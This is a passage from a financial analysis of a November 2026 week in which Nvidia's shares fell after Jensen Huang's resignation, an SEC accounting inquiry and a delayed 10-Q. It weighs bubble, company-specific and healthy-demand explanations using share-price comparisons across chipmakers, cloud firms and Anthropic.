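The rebound on 23 November is further evidence that leadership mattered. Huang's return brought Nvidia no new orders, yet the Nasdaq was up 6.9% late that day. Some of that rise was probably an ordinary recovery after a very bad week. But if one company's choice of chief executive could help lift the whole index that much, the choice mattered to other companies too.

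### Why Huang mattered to other companies

*If You Bought Nvidia Stock One Year Ago* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein as saying, "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" Bernstein cut its price target for the shares from $400 to $200 five days before Nvidia reported, so weak results can't have been the reason. The lower target was still 23% above the share price at the end of that week. Liz Thomas, a strategist at the financial company SoFi, compared Jensen Huang with Apple's Steve Jobs and asked what would happen to Nvidia "without the visionary".

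Thomas also thought Huang's exit raised questions about circular financing. A new chief executive might be less willing than Huang to back customers with Nvidia's money. A neocloud that needed Nvidia's guarantee to borrow would then buy fewer chips, even if its own customers wanted as much computing power as before. It would also buy less memory, networking equipment and electricity, so other suppliers had reason to worry about who ran Nvidia.

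The other reason was that Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell advanced chips in China, and a chief executive whom officials trust is better placed to get it. Huang had held a security clearance from the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear programs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said such clearances gave access to information needed to help design computer systems. The department revoked Huang's clearance when he resigned and had "no plans" to restore it, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Huang therefore returned to Nvidia with less official trust than he had before the scandal, even though the board had consulted the government about him.

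Some investors moved from Nvidia to other AI suppliers. On the day Huang resigned, the fund manager Stephanie Link said she had sold her Nvidia shares and bought more of Micron, which she called "a cleaner story", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's CEO Exit Reshapes the AI Trade* (2026). Micron makes memory chips for the same data centers that buy Nvidia's processors, so it would be an odd choice for someone who expected AI spending to collapse. Others on the television panel with her suggested Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Apple and Alphabet.

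At least one fund had to sell for a reason unrelated to AI. The Founders100 fund invests in companies run by their founders, and Nvidia made up more than 6% of it. The fund's investment chief said it would have to sell the shares within 90 days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia After Jensen Huang*. One fund's sales are unlikely to have moved Nvidia's price much, and Huang returned long before the deadline.

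There were also early signs that the scandal could cost Nvidia sales. Martin reports that some firms that resell Nvidia's systems had heard from uneasy customers, and that at least one customer was delaying a purchase. The head of one of these firms described that customer as "a very conservative company" that wanted to avoid trouble if the inquiry went badly. Such a delay is much less serious than a large cloud company canceling an order, and Kress said on 17 November that customers fully supported Nvidia.

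The argument is harder to reconcile with Friday 20 November, when Micron, Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom fell almost as far as Nvidia. If the problem had been confined to Nvidia, its rivals should have gained from it, or at least lost much less. The best answer is that the four companies share customers that depend on Nvidia's financing. That is plausible for the neoclouds, but it means that some demand for AI chips depends on Nvidia's support, so the fall would be evidence about AI demand as well as about Nvidia.

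### What happens after a chief executive leaves over personal conduct

Past scandals suggest that Nvidia's shares could have struggled even if its business stayed healthy. CBS News' *Nvidia could struggle to regain investor trust, other CEO scandals suggest* (2026) cites research by the financial services firm StoneX on companies whose chief executives left over personal conduct. These companies' shares did worse than the S&P 500's average return in the year after the departure. HP's shares, for example, fell nearly 29% in the 12 months after Mark Hurd left.

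Researchers at the University of Denver give a larger figure for HP, saying its shares dropped nearly 10% immediately and more than 40% within a year. A 10% drop followed by a 29% fall comes to 36%, so the starting date explains only part of the difference. The researchers may also have measured to the lowest point of the year, while CBS measured to the end.

The StoneX result can't show that the departures caused the poor returns. A company may do badly because of the scandal, because it loses a good manager, or because it already had problems that the scandal brought to light. Such cases are also rare enough for a few bad ones to pull the average down. According to Daniels College of Business' *The Daniels Effect*, Michael Nalick and colleagues at Denver studied 59 cases of personal misconduct by chief executives and 324 of financial misconduct, mainly to see who kept their jobs. Most of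 the chief executives in the personal cases lost their jobs, while about half of those in the financial cases kept theirs.

*Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes a 2021 study of 187 forced exits at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. When a board removed a chief executive whose company's shares had beaten the market, the shares fell 3.4% around the news and trailed the market by a median of 13 percentage points over the next three years. It isn't obvious that Huang belongs in that group, because Nvidia's shares had risen enormously during his 33 years in charge but, as Tangermann notes, had lost more than 14% in the latest 12 months.

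The initial fall in Nvidia's shares was larger than usual. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI'* that they fell about 14% on the news before recovering some of the loss. Tangermann put Thursday's fall at just over 5%. If the shares closed near that level, about half of the week's loss had come by Wednesday, while Huang was still in charge. Investors were therefore reacting to the scandal as well as to the loss of Huang.

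An older study also points to the scandal, rather than Huang's exit, as the cause of the trouble. Companies that fired their chief executives after personal indiscretions did just as poorly as those that kept them, according to Fortune (2015). Sexual indiscretions were the most common kind, but dishonesty hurt performance more. If the same applied to Nvidia, Huang's return would not have solved the problem, especially if investors cared most about whether he had been open with the board. On 3 December, Huang said at a Senate hearing that he had not told the directors about the affair with the Megaspeed executive.

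None of these studies fits Nvidia well, because they compare companies over a year or more and Huang was away for 11 days. After he was reinstated, Nalick (2026) argued in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang is getting his CEO job back* that companies perform better when boards take executives' misbehavior seriously. The research makes a fall in November unsurprising, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the 23% fall in one week was due to Huang's departure.

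### What Reuters reported about the SEC

On 20 November, the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, Reuters reported that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues at the company. It cited two people briefed on the matter (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The New York Times confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

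Neither Reuters nor the Times could say exactly which accounting issues the SEC was looking at. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia did not respond to either news organization. Reuters noted that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and that many end without enforcement action.

The Wall Street Journal had reported the civil investigation on 17 November, the day of Nvidia's results. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the Journal said the inquiry covered whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, though it couldn't establish the precise focus. The Reuters report was more worrying because it mentioned accounting. A company can leave out something important and still report the right profit, but an accounting problem could mean the profit figure is wrong, and a price of 12 times yearly profit looks cheap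 only to investors who trust that figure.

Reuters and the Times both noted that Nvidia had changed how it reported sales by country. Until 2025 the company sorted revenue by billing address. It then switched to the location of each customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the list. The Times said Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 article about Megaspeed.

The change moved revenue from one country to another without altering the total. If the SEC's concern was limited to this, investors might have been misled about where Nvidia's chips were going, but the company would still have sold as many as it reported. Nobody outside the inquiry knew whether the SEC had wider concerns, so investors had to price the shares without that information.

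### The delayed 10-Q

Nvidia published its results without the usual 10-Q and had until 5:30 p.m. on Friday 4 December to file one on time. On Tuesday 1 December, Kress told a conference that "we do still expect, of course, to be on time" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). On Friday, the shares fell 7.8% after a report that the filing would probably be late. Nvidia confirmed the delay that evening and said it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls.

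Financial controls are the rules and checks that keep mistakes and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. A material weakness is a flaw in these controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go unnoticed. A company can have one even if its accounts contain no misstatements.

The first weakness concerned what accountants call the control environment. Nvidia said that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as its policies required. The second was that Nvidia had not properly assessed internal reports about executives' relationships or passed them on to the right people. Someone had therefore raised concerns before the scandal became public. Nvidia's policy didn't specify when staff had to pass a report on, even if it involved an executive officer or the accounts.

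The inquiry had also grown to cover Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees and the conduct of Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations. Puri had a relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The US government has accused a co-founder of that company of involvement in chip smuggling. Nvidia was also checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had broken American rules, and whether they affected its accounts. It said it would review its public disclosures after that week's hearings in Congress.

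The board's audit committee decided on 3 December that investors should no longer rely on the conclusion about Nvidia's controls in its last annual report, or on the opinion on those controls from its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) describes the decision more loosely, as though it applied to PwC's earlier reports in general. Of PwC's opinions, the decision covered only the one on Nvidia's controls, which is separate from its opinion on the financial statements.

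Nvidia said it knew of no misstatement in financial statements it had already issued, and it had not announced a restatement, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that this "appears to remove the bigger risk". Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting analyst, had expected a material weakness and found the notice unusually informative. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, called the delay "a pretty unusual step" for such a large company.

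In 2006, a review of how Nvidia had granted stock options also delayed a 10-Q by several weeks and put its Nasdaq listing at risk. The company eventually corrected three years of accounts. The current review may end differently because it began with executives' conduct rather than a question about accounting. Nvidia also expects to file within the five-day extension this time, which would leave little time for a major correction.

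Swissquote's Ipek Ozkardeskaya told Dow Jones that uncertainty about the accounts made the shares harder to value. Analysts at Bernstein thought investors might sell first even if executives' behavior was the only reason for the delay. Kathleen Brooks of XTB said further revelations could force Huang out again.

Early on Monday 7 December the shares fell another 5.3%, to about $131.40. That was almost 5% above their close on Friday 20 November, when investors had only anonymous reports about the accounts. They may have feared something worse than weak controls then, although Huang's return since could also explain some of the difference.

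### What this means for the results of 17 November

Investors learned of the material weaknesses two weeks after the results, so the disclosure can't have caused the fall in November. But it makes their earlier worries look more reasonable. If the controls were unreliable at the end of the last fiscal year, in January 2026, they were already unreliable when Nvidia made its record sales.

Whether the $115.8 billion in revenue is in doubt depends on what the inquiries find:

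| Possible finding | Effect on reported revenue | Other likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| Executives hid relationships | None by itself | Discipline, or another change of leadership |
| Nvidia should have treated Megaspeed as a related party | Usually none | Nvidia would have to publish the value of their dealings |
| Reporting by headquarters misled investors | None on the total | Possible SEC penalties |
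| Shipments broke export rules | Probably little | Fines, and sales that Nvidia couldn't repeat |
| Nvidia recorded sales wrongly | Revenue would change | Corrected accounts |

Dow Jones reports that analysts were watching whether Nvidia would classify Megaspeed as a related party, meaning a person or company with close enough ties to influence the terms of a deal. None of the published reports says that Nvidia recorded sales wrongly. An error would have to remove $6.7 billion, almost 6% of revenue, to bring the quarter down to the consensus estimate.

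Illegal exports would be harder to reconcile with the claim that the results showed healthy demand. At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, though he said he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted any. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia in an investigation into chip smuggling, according to MarketWatch. People who use smuggled chips still want AI, and somebody has paid for the chips. But if the government stops the smuggling, Nvidia can't count on those buyers, and a forecast that included them would be too high. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the quarter's revenue came from smuggled chips.

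The results also came with less assurance than annual ones, because auditors review quarterly figures before a company files its 10-Q but don't audit them. Nvidia's statement about its earlier accounts was reassuring, but the company still hadn't filed its report for the quarter to 25 October. The extension gives it until 9 December to do so. Kress and Huang will both have to certify the report, even though the inquiry into Huang is still open.

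## What the evidence says about the three readings

Until Nvidia files its accounts, share prices are the main evidence for choosing between the three readings. If the AI boom passed its tests, AI shares should have held up or recovered quickly. If the week exposed a bubble, AI shares should have fallen together and stayed down. If the problem was specific to Nvidia, its shares should have fallen further than its rivals' and recovered when the problem eased.

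### Before the results, after them, and on Friday

The table splits Nvidia's loss for the week into three parts.

| Period | Start | End | Loss per share | Part of the week's loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday, before the results | $162.85 | $156.14 | $6.71 | 18% | 4.1% |
| Wednesday and Thursday | $156.14 | $145.98 | $10.16 | 27% | 6.5% |
| Friday | $145.98 | $125.53 | $20.45 | 55% | 14.0% |
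| Whole week | $162.85 | $125.53 | $37.32 | 100% | 22.9% |

The three percentage falls compound to a loss of 22.9% (0.959 × 0.935 × 0.860 = 0.771). Their sum is larger because each fall starts from a lower price than the last.

The results can't have caused the first 18% of the loss, because investors hadn't seen them yet. The other 82% came afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the results caused it. Traders in a share as heavily traded as Nvidia's respond to published figures within minutes, and they first pushed the price up by more than 5%. Some of Wednesday's fall could have come from investors reconsidering the results, since by then they had heard the earnings call and had a night to study the forecast. That is much less likely to explain Friday's fall. By then investors had also read the Federal Reserve's minutes and a short seller's accusations against Advanced Micro Devices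 (AMD), and had watched Anthropic's shares slide from their opening price. Because Friday's fall came after all of these, its timing doesn't show which of them was responsible.

Nearly a third of Friday's loss came in the first 15 minutes of trading, so Reuters' afternoon report on the SEC inquiry can't explain all of it, and may explain much less than the remainder. The shares stood at $130.91 at 2:40 p.m. About half an hour later they were at $128.13, according to *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (Phillips, 2026). If Reuters published between those times, its report can account for at most $5.38 of the day's loss, or about a quarter.

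The broader S&P 500, by contrast, hovered near Thursday's close early on and then slid through the afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026). At 2:07 p.m., BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026) put the index 10% below its record, which works out at a loss of about 2% on the day, more than half of its eventual 3.7% fall. Asian chip shares had been falling hours earlier. Taiwan's main index, in which TSMC is by far the largest company, lost 6.2%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.3% and Nvidia plunges 14% after news about SEC* (2026).

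### Nvidia compared with other shares

Economists isolate the effect of news about one company by subtracting the change in similar companies' share prices from the change in its own over the same period, a method called an event study. If Nvidia's shares fall 5% while its rivals' fall 4%, only about one percentage point of Nvidia's fall is likely to come from its own news.

The table compares Nvidia with other shares on four days of the week and on Monday 23 November, when Huang returned. The figures for Monday the 16th come from Reuters and show prices about an hour before the close. Those for the 18th come from EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Advances 0.42% as Dow and S&P 500 Both Decline* (2026), and the chipmakers' falls on the 19th from 新浪网's *美股AI芯片板块集体收跌，超威半导体跌7.72%* (2026). The last two columns draw mainly on 이's *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as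 Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The PHLX index tracks large chip companies listed in the US. A dash means these reports give no figure.

| | Mon 16 Nov | Wed 18 Nov | Thu 19 Nov | Fri 20 Nov | Mon 23 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.2% | −2.9% | −3.7% | −14.0% | +31.5% |
| AMD | – | +5.3% | −7.7% | −13.3% | +6.9% |
| Broadcom | – | +3.6% | −2% to −3% | −12.2% | – |
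| PHLX chip index | −4.6% | – | – | −10.7% | +14% |
| CoreWeave | −6.2% | −4.1% | – | −12.0% | +22.3% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | −2.5% to −3.3% | – | – | – | +3.5% to +6.6% |
| S&P 500 | −1.8% | −0.2% | −2.0% | −3.7% | +4.7% |

Nvidia's 3.7% fall on Thursday follows from EconoTimes' figure for Wednesday.

On Monday the 16th Nvidia did slightly better than the chip index, and Intel and Micron both lost more than 6%. That favors the bubble reading over the company reading, though Reuters attributed the selling to Huang's resignation. Investors weren't selling shares in general, since 21 companies in the S&P 500 reached their highest price in a year and only six their lowest. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at Baird, thought investors were trying other parts of the market. On Tuesday Nvidia barely moved while the S&P 500 lost 1.1%.

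Wednesday's trading best supports the company reading. Investors had just learned that customers wanted all the chips Nvidia could make, and they bought AMD and Broadcom while selling Nvidia. Nvidia did about seven percentage points worse than the average of those two. CoreWeave, which depended on Nvidia's promise to buy its spare capacity, also fell, while its rival Nebius rose 0.9%. Anyone who expected AI spending to collapse soon would hardly have bought AMD. But AMD had also lost 8.75% the previous Friday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026), so part of its gain may have been a recovery.

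Thursday's prices are harder to interpret. More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), and an index of smaller companies lost 2.2%. AMD fell the most among the big chipmakers because Hunterbrook accused it of circular deals like Nvidia's. The accusation was bad news about AMD in particular, but it also made a practice that critics associated with Nvidia look more widespread.

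Friday's selling, in contrast, was concentrated in AI shares, and Nvidia's rivals fell almost as far as Nvidia did. General Mills rose 3.7%, according to AsiaOne's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026), and Walmart rose 1.5%, according to Xinhua. The large cloud companies probably lost much less than the chipmakers, since the consumer sector that includes Amazon fell 3.5% and the communications sector, whose largest companies are Alphabet and Meta, fell less. Such a gap makes sense if investors expected less spending on data centers, because cloud companies would keep money they would otherwise have paid to chipmakers.

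From Tuesday's close to Friday's, Nvidia lost 19.6%, AMD 15.7% and Broadcom between 11% and 12%. The two rivals' average loss was about 13.5%, so roughly six percentage points of Nvidia's fall, or three-tenths of it, were specific to Nvidia. Almost all of that gap opened on Wednesday. Two rivals are a small comparison group, and the method assumes that Nvidia's problems didn't affect them. If some investors sold AMD because they had lost confidence in Nvidia, Nvidia's problems caused more than three-tenths of its fall.

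### A test from Huang's return

Monday 23 November helps to show how much Nvidia's problems affected other companies, because the main news that day was about Nvidia's leadership, not demand for chips. Nvidia rose 31.5% and the chip index rose 14%, or 0.44 times as much. If bad news about Nvidia spreads to the same extent, Nvidia's 14% fall on 20 November would explain about 6.2 percentage points of the index's 10.7% fall that day. The same calculation for AMD would explain only 3 points of its 13.3% fall.

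This calculation is rough. Futures prices had pointed to a rise on Monday even before the news about Huang, according to JC Post's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some of the gain at other chipmakers was therefore an ordinary recovery, so the calculation overstates their dependence on Nvidia, which strengthens the result. It could also understate that dependence, because doubts about Nvidia's accounts may spread more easily than doubts about its chief executive, especially a day after Hunterbrook's accusations. Even so, it's hard to explain a 13% fall at AMD by Nvidia's problems alone.

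Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments took Monday's rise as proof that Huang was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade", according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The part about Nvidia is well supported. Nvidia gained about $39.50 a share, more than it had lost in the previous week. Its price of about $165 was 5.7% above the close before the results, similar to its gain in the first hours after they came out.

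The second half needs qualifying because other companies recovered less. The S&P 500 regained just over half of the week's loss. Caterpillar, which sells equipment for data center construction, rose 7.2% after losing 15% the week before, which left it about 9% below its 13 November price. GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, was still down about 6%. The question of who runs Nvidia was settled for the moment, but investors remained less confident about the build-out than they had been ten days earlier.

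Oracle's shares rose 12.3% that day, but the company had also announced that it had all the money it needed to supply computing power to OpenAI, so we can't attribute the whole gain to Huang.

### Falls that began before the scandal

The chip index had been weakening since the summer. It was up 106.6% for the year in mid-June but only around 43% by 16 November, according to Reuters. That means the index fell about 31% between those dates. It was already well below its June level when Nvidia reached its own record in October.

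The company reading does not explain the selloff on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections and three days before Nvidia's board opened its inquiry into Huang. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% that day, more than on 20 November, and all 11 of its sectors fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called it "a true panic" about chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI.

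Nvidia's shares lost about $114 from their record close, $52 of it before the scandal and $62 after. Phillips gives the record close, on 6 October, as $239.24. The shares had dropped to about $187 by 6 November, the last close before the scandal, and to $125.53 two weeks later. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) notes that the earlier decline makes it harder to separate Huang's exit from doubts about AI valuations. It also reports that StoneX's research on past scandals covered just 12 companies, five of which beat the S&P 500 in the following year.

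These earlier falls fit both the bubble reading and a more modest explanation. If new limits on data centers slow construction, suppliers will earn less than investors had expected, even if the old prices were reasonable at the time. According to Radar Digital, Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners said investors were reassessing AI companies because construction might slow and new projects had fewer sources of funding. Analysts at Barclays thought the risks would make the build-out "slower and more selective rather than derail it".

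### Interest rates

Higher interest rates were already a plausible cause before the week began. 樊 reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from 4.85% to 5.15% in the week to 13 November. Deutsche Bank expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in December, January and March, to between 4.5% and 4.75%. The December meeting was due on the 8th and 9th.

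A simple formula shows what that should do to share prices. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate,

share price = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate).

Suppose the required return is five percentage points above the growth rate. If bond yields rise by 0.3 points and investors require the same increase in the return on shares, the gap becomes 5.3 points and the price falls by 5.7%. If yields then drop by about 0.2 points, the price rises by about 4%. The effect is larger for companies whose growth investors expect to last longest, because their gap is smaller to begin with.

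If rates had been driving AI shares, the shares should have fallen in the week to 13 November, when yields rose, and risen the next week, when yields fell. They did the reverse, with the Nasdaq gaining 3.5% in the first week and losing 10% in the second, the week of the results, while the ten-year yield fell from about 5.14% to 4.93%. The homebuilder Lennar, whose customers need mortgages, rose 1% on Friday, as one would expect when yields fall.

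The expected rate rise in December was hardly news either. Traders put the probability of a quarter-point rise at almost 87% on 13 November and at 93.7% on the 16th. That increase adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the expected rate.

Expensive borrowing could also have hurt AI companies by making data centers harder to finance. If so, the heaviest borrowers should have fallen most. CoreWeave, a heavy borrower, lost 12.0% on Friday, a little less than AMD and Nvidia, so the evidence for this is weak too. Rates did seem to matter for a few hours on 25 November. Scripps News' *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) described AI shares falling as new figures showed high inflation, but the market recovered most of its losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

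### Limits on access to AI chips

On 16 November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in third countries. This should have hurt Nvidia's shares more than most chipmakers' shares, because Nvidia makes most of these chips. It could also have hurt the shares of cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers abroad. Most of the fall should have come on the 16th, or whenever investors learned of the rule.

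The new rule probably explains little of the week's loss. Nvidia's shares fell 4.2% on the day of the rule, less than the chip index. The next day the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, presumably taking the rule into account. On 23 November members of Congress from both parties called for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips, yet the shares had their best day since 2003. Reuters reported that Huang's departure had prompted the rule, so any effect the rule had would support the company reading anyway.

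### Prices after 20 November

Huang's return lifted Nvidia's shares after the record weekly loss, but they had lost most of the gain two weeks later. The prices marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in Xinhua's report and in Dow Jones' report of 7 December.

| Date | Nvidia's share price | Change from the row above | Part of the 23 November gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 20 November | $125.53 | | |
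| Mon 23 November | about $165 | +31.5% | 100% |
| Thu 3 December | about $150.50 | −9% | 63% |
| Fri 4 December | about $138.75 | −7.8% | 33% |
| Mon 7 December, early trading | $131.40 | −5.3% | 15% |

The drop on 4 December followed news about the delayed 10-Q, so events at Nvidia itself were behind both that fall and the jump on 23 November. But they don't explain everything, because the stock had already lost about 9% between 23 November and 3 December, when the whole AI trade was unsteady.

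The broader market did better. By 27 November the S&P 500 had gained 5.6% in a week, its best since April 2025, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were then within 1% of their closes on 17 November, just before Nvidia reported, despite one of the worst weeks in years in between. This recovery counts against the stronger form of the bubble reading, in which the results set off a lasting collapse.

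Chipmakers remained much weaker. The PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, despite the 14% jump on 23 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Nvidia's fall accounts for only a small part of this, because the index caps each company's weight. A loss that large among the main suppliers of the build-out is the best price evidence for the bubble reading, or at least for the milder view that investors had expected too much spending.

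Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose after a poor start. They fell below the $83 offer price within a week of listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). On 27 November they rose 11% to $91.88, implying a previous close of about $83. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That puts them at about $120, up roughly 31% in a week and above their peak on the first day of trading.

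Anyone who judged the IPO by whether the shares held $83 would therefore have called it a success on 20 November, a failure a few days later and a success again in December. The later price is better evidence than the first day's, because the banks' discount and the shortage of shares on the opening morning matter less after two weeks. But the offering included only about 5% of Anthropic's shares, so a fairly small number of eager buyers could still move the price a lot.

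On 4 December, Nvidia was worth about 11% less than before its results, while Anthropic was worth about 45% more than at its IPO price. Investors who thought AI itself was a bubble would have had little reason to pay more for a company that sells only AI. The gap is easier to explain if investors had become warier of chipmakers, and of Nvidia in particular, but still expected people to pay for AI.

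### The evidence that could decide

The first document to check is Nvidia's 10-Q, due by 9 December. If it confirms revenue of $115.8 billion, the demand described in the results was real, which rules out the most serious version of the company reading. A lower figure would also weaken the optimistic reading, since the record quarter is half of its case. Nvidia's commitments to customers are also worth checking. Radar Digital reports that Nvidia had disclosed potential commitments of up to $32 billion to specialized cloud providers, and that its Singapore subsidiary recorded about $104 billion of outside revenue in 2025, close to half of worldwide sales. More detail on where the chips sold by that subsidiary went would help show how much of the demand Nvidia can count on.

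The SEC's inquiry will probably take longer, and its scope may be more informative than its outcome. Penalties for misleading statements about executives or sales by country would support the view that Nvidia's problems were specific to the company. Charges over how Nvidia recorded sales to companies it finances would be evidence about the whole industry, because AMD and others have been accused of similar deals.

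Customers' spending plans for 2027 are the most direct test of the bubble reading. The large cloud companies usually give them with their year-end results, in late January and early February. Kress expected the five largest to invest $1.3 trillion, and Nvidia's forecast implies that its revenue will grow by about $317 billion in fiscal 2028. If the five cut their plans by 10%, they would invest $130 billion less, only part of which would have gone to Nvidia. The reasons for a cut would matter as much as its size, because a company that can't get permission to build data centers still wants the chips. If a company cut spending because its data centers didn't earn enough, that would be evidence for the bubble reading that was missing in November.

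If the plans hold up and Nvidia still trails AMD and Broadcom, the company reading will look stronger.

Anthropic's first results as a listed company will show whether AI's users are paying more. It added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, and it would need revenue of more than $22.4 billion in the fourth to avoid another smaller increase. Its computing costs will be at least as important, because rising revenue won't help cloud companies and chipmakers for long unless Anthropic can eventually pay for its computing without new money from investors.
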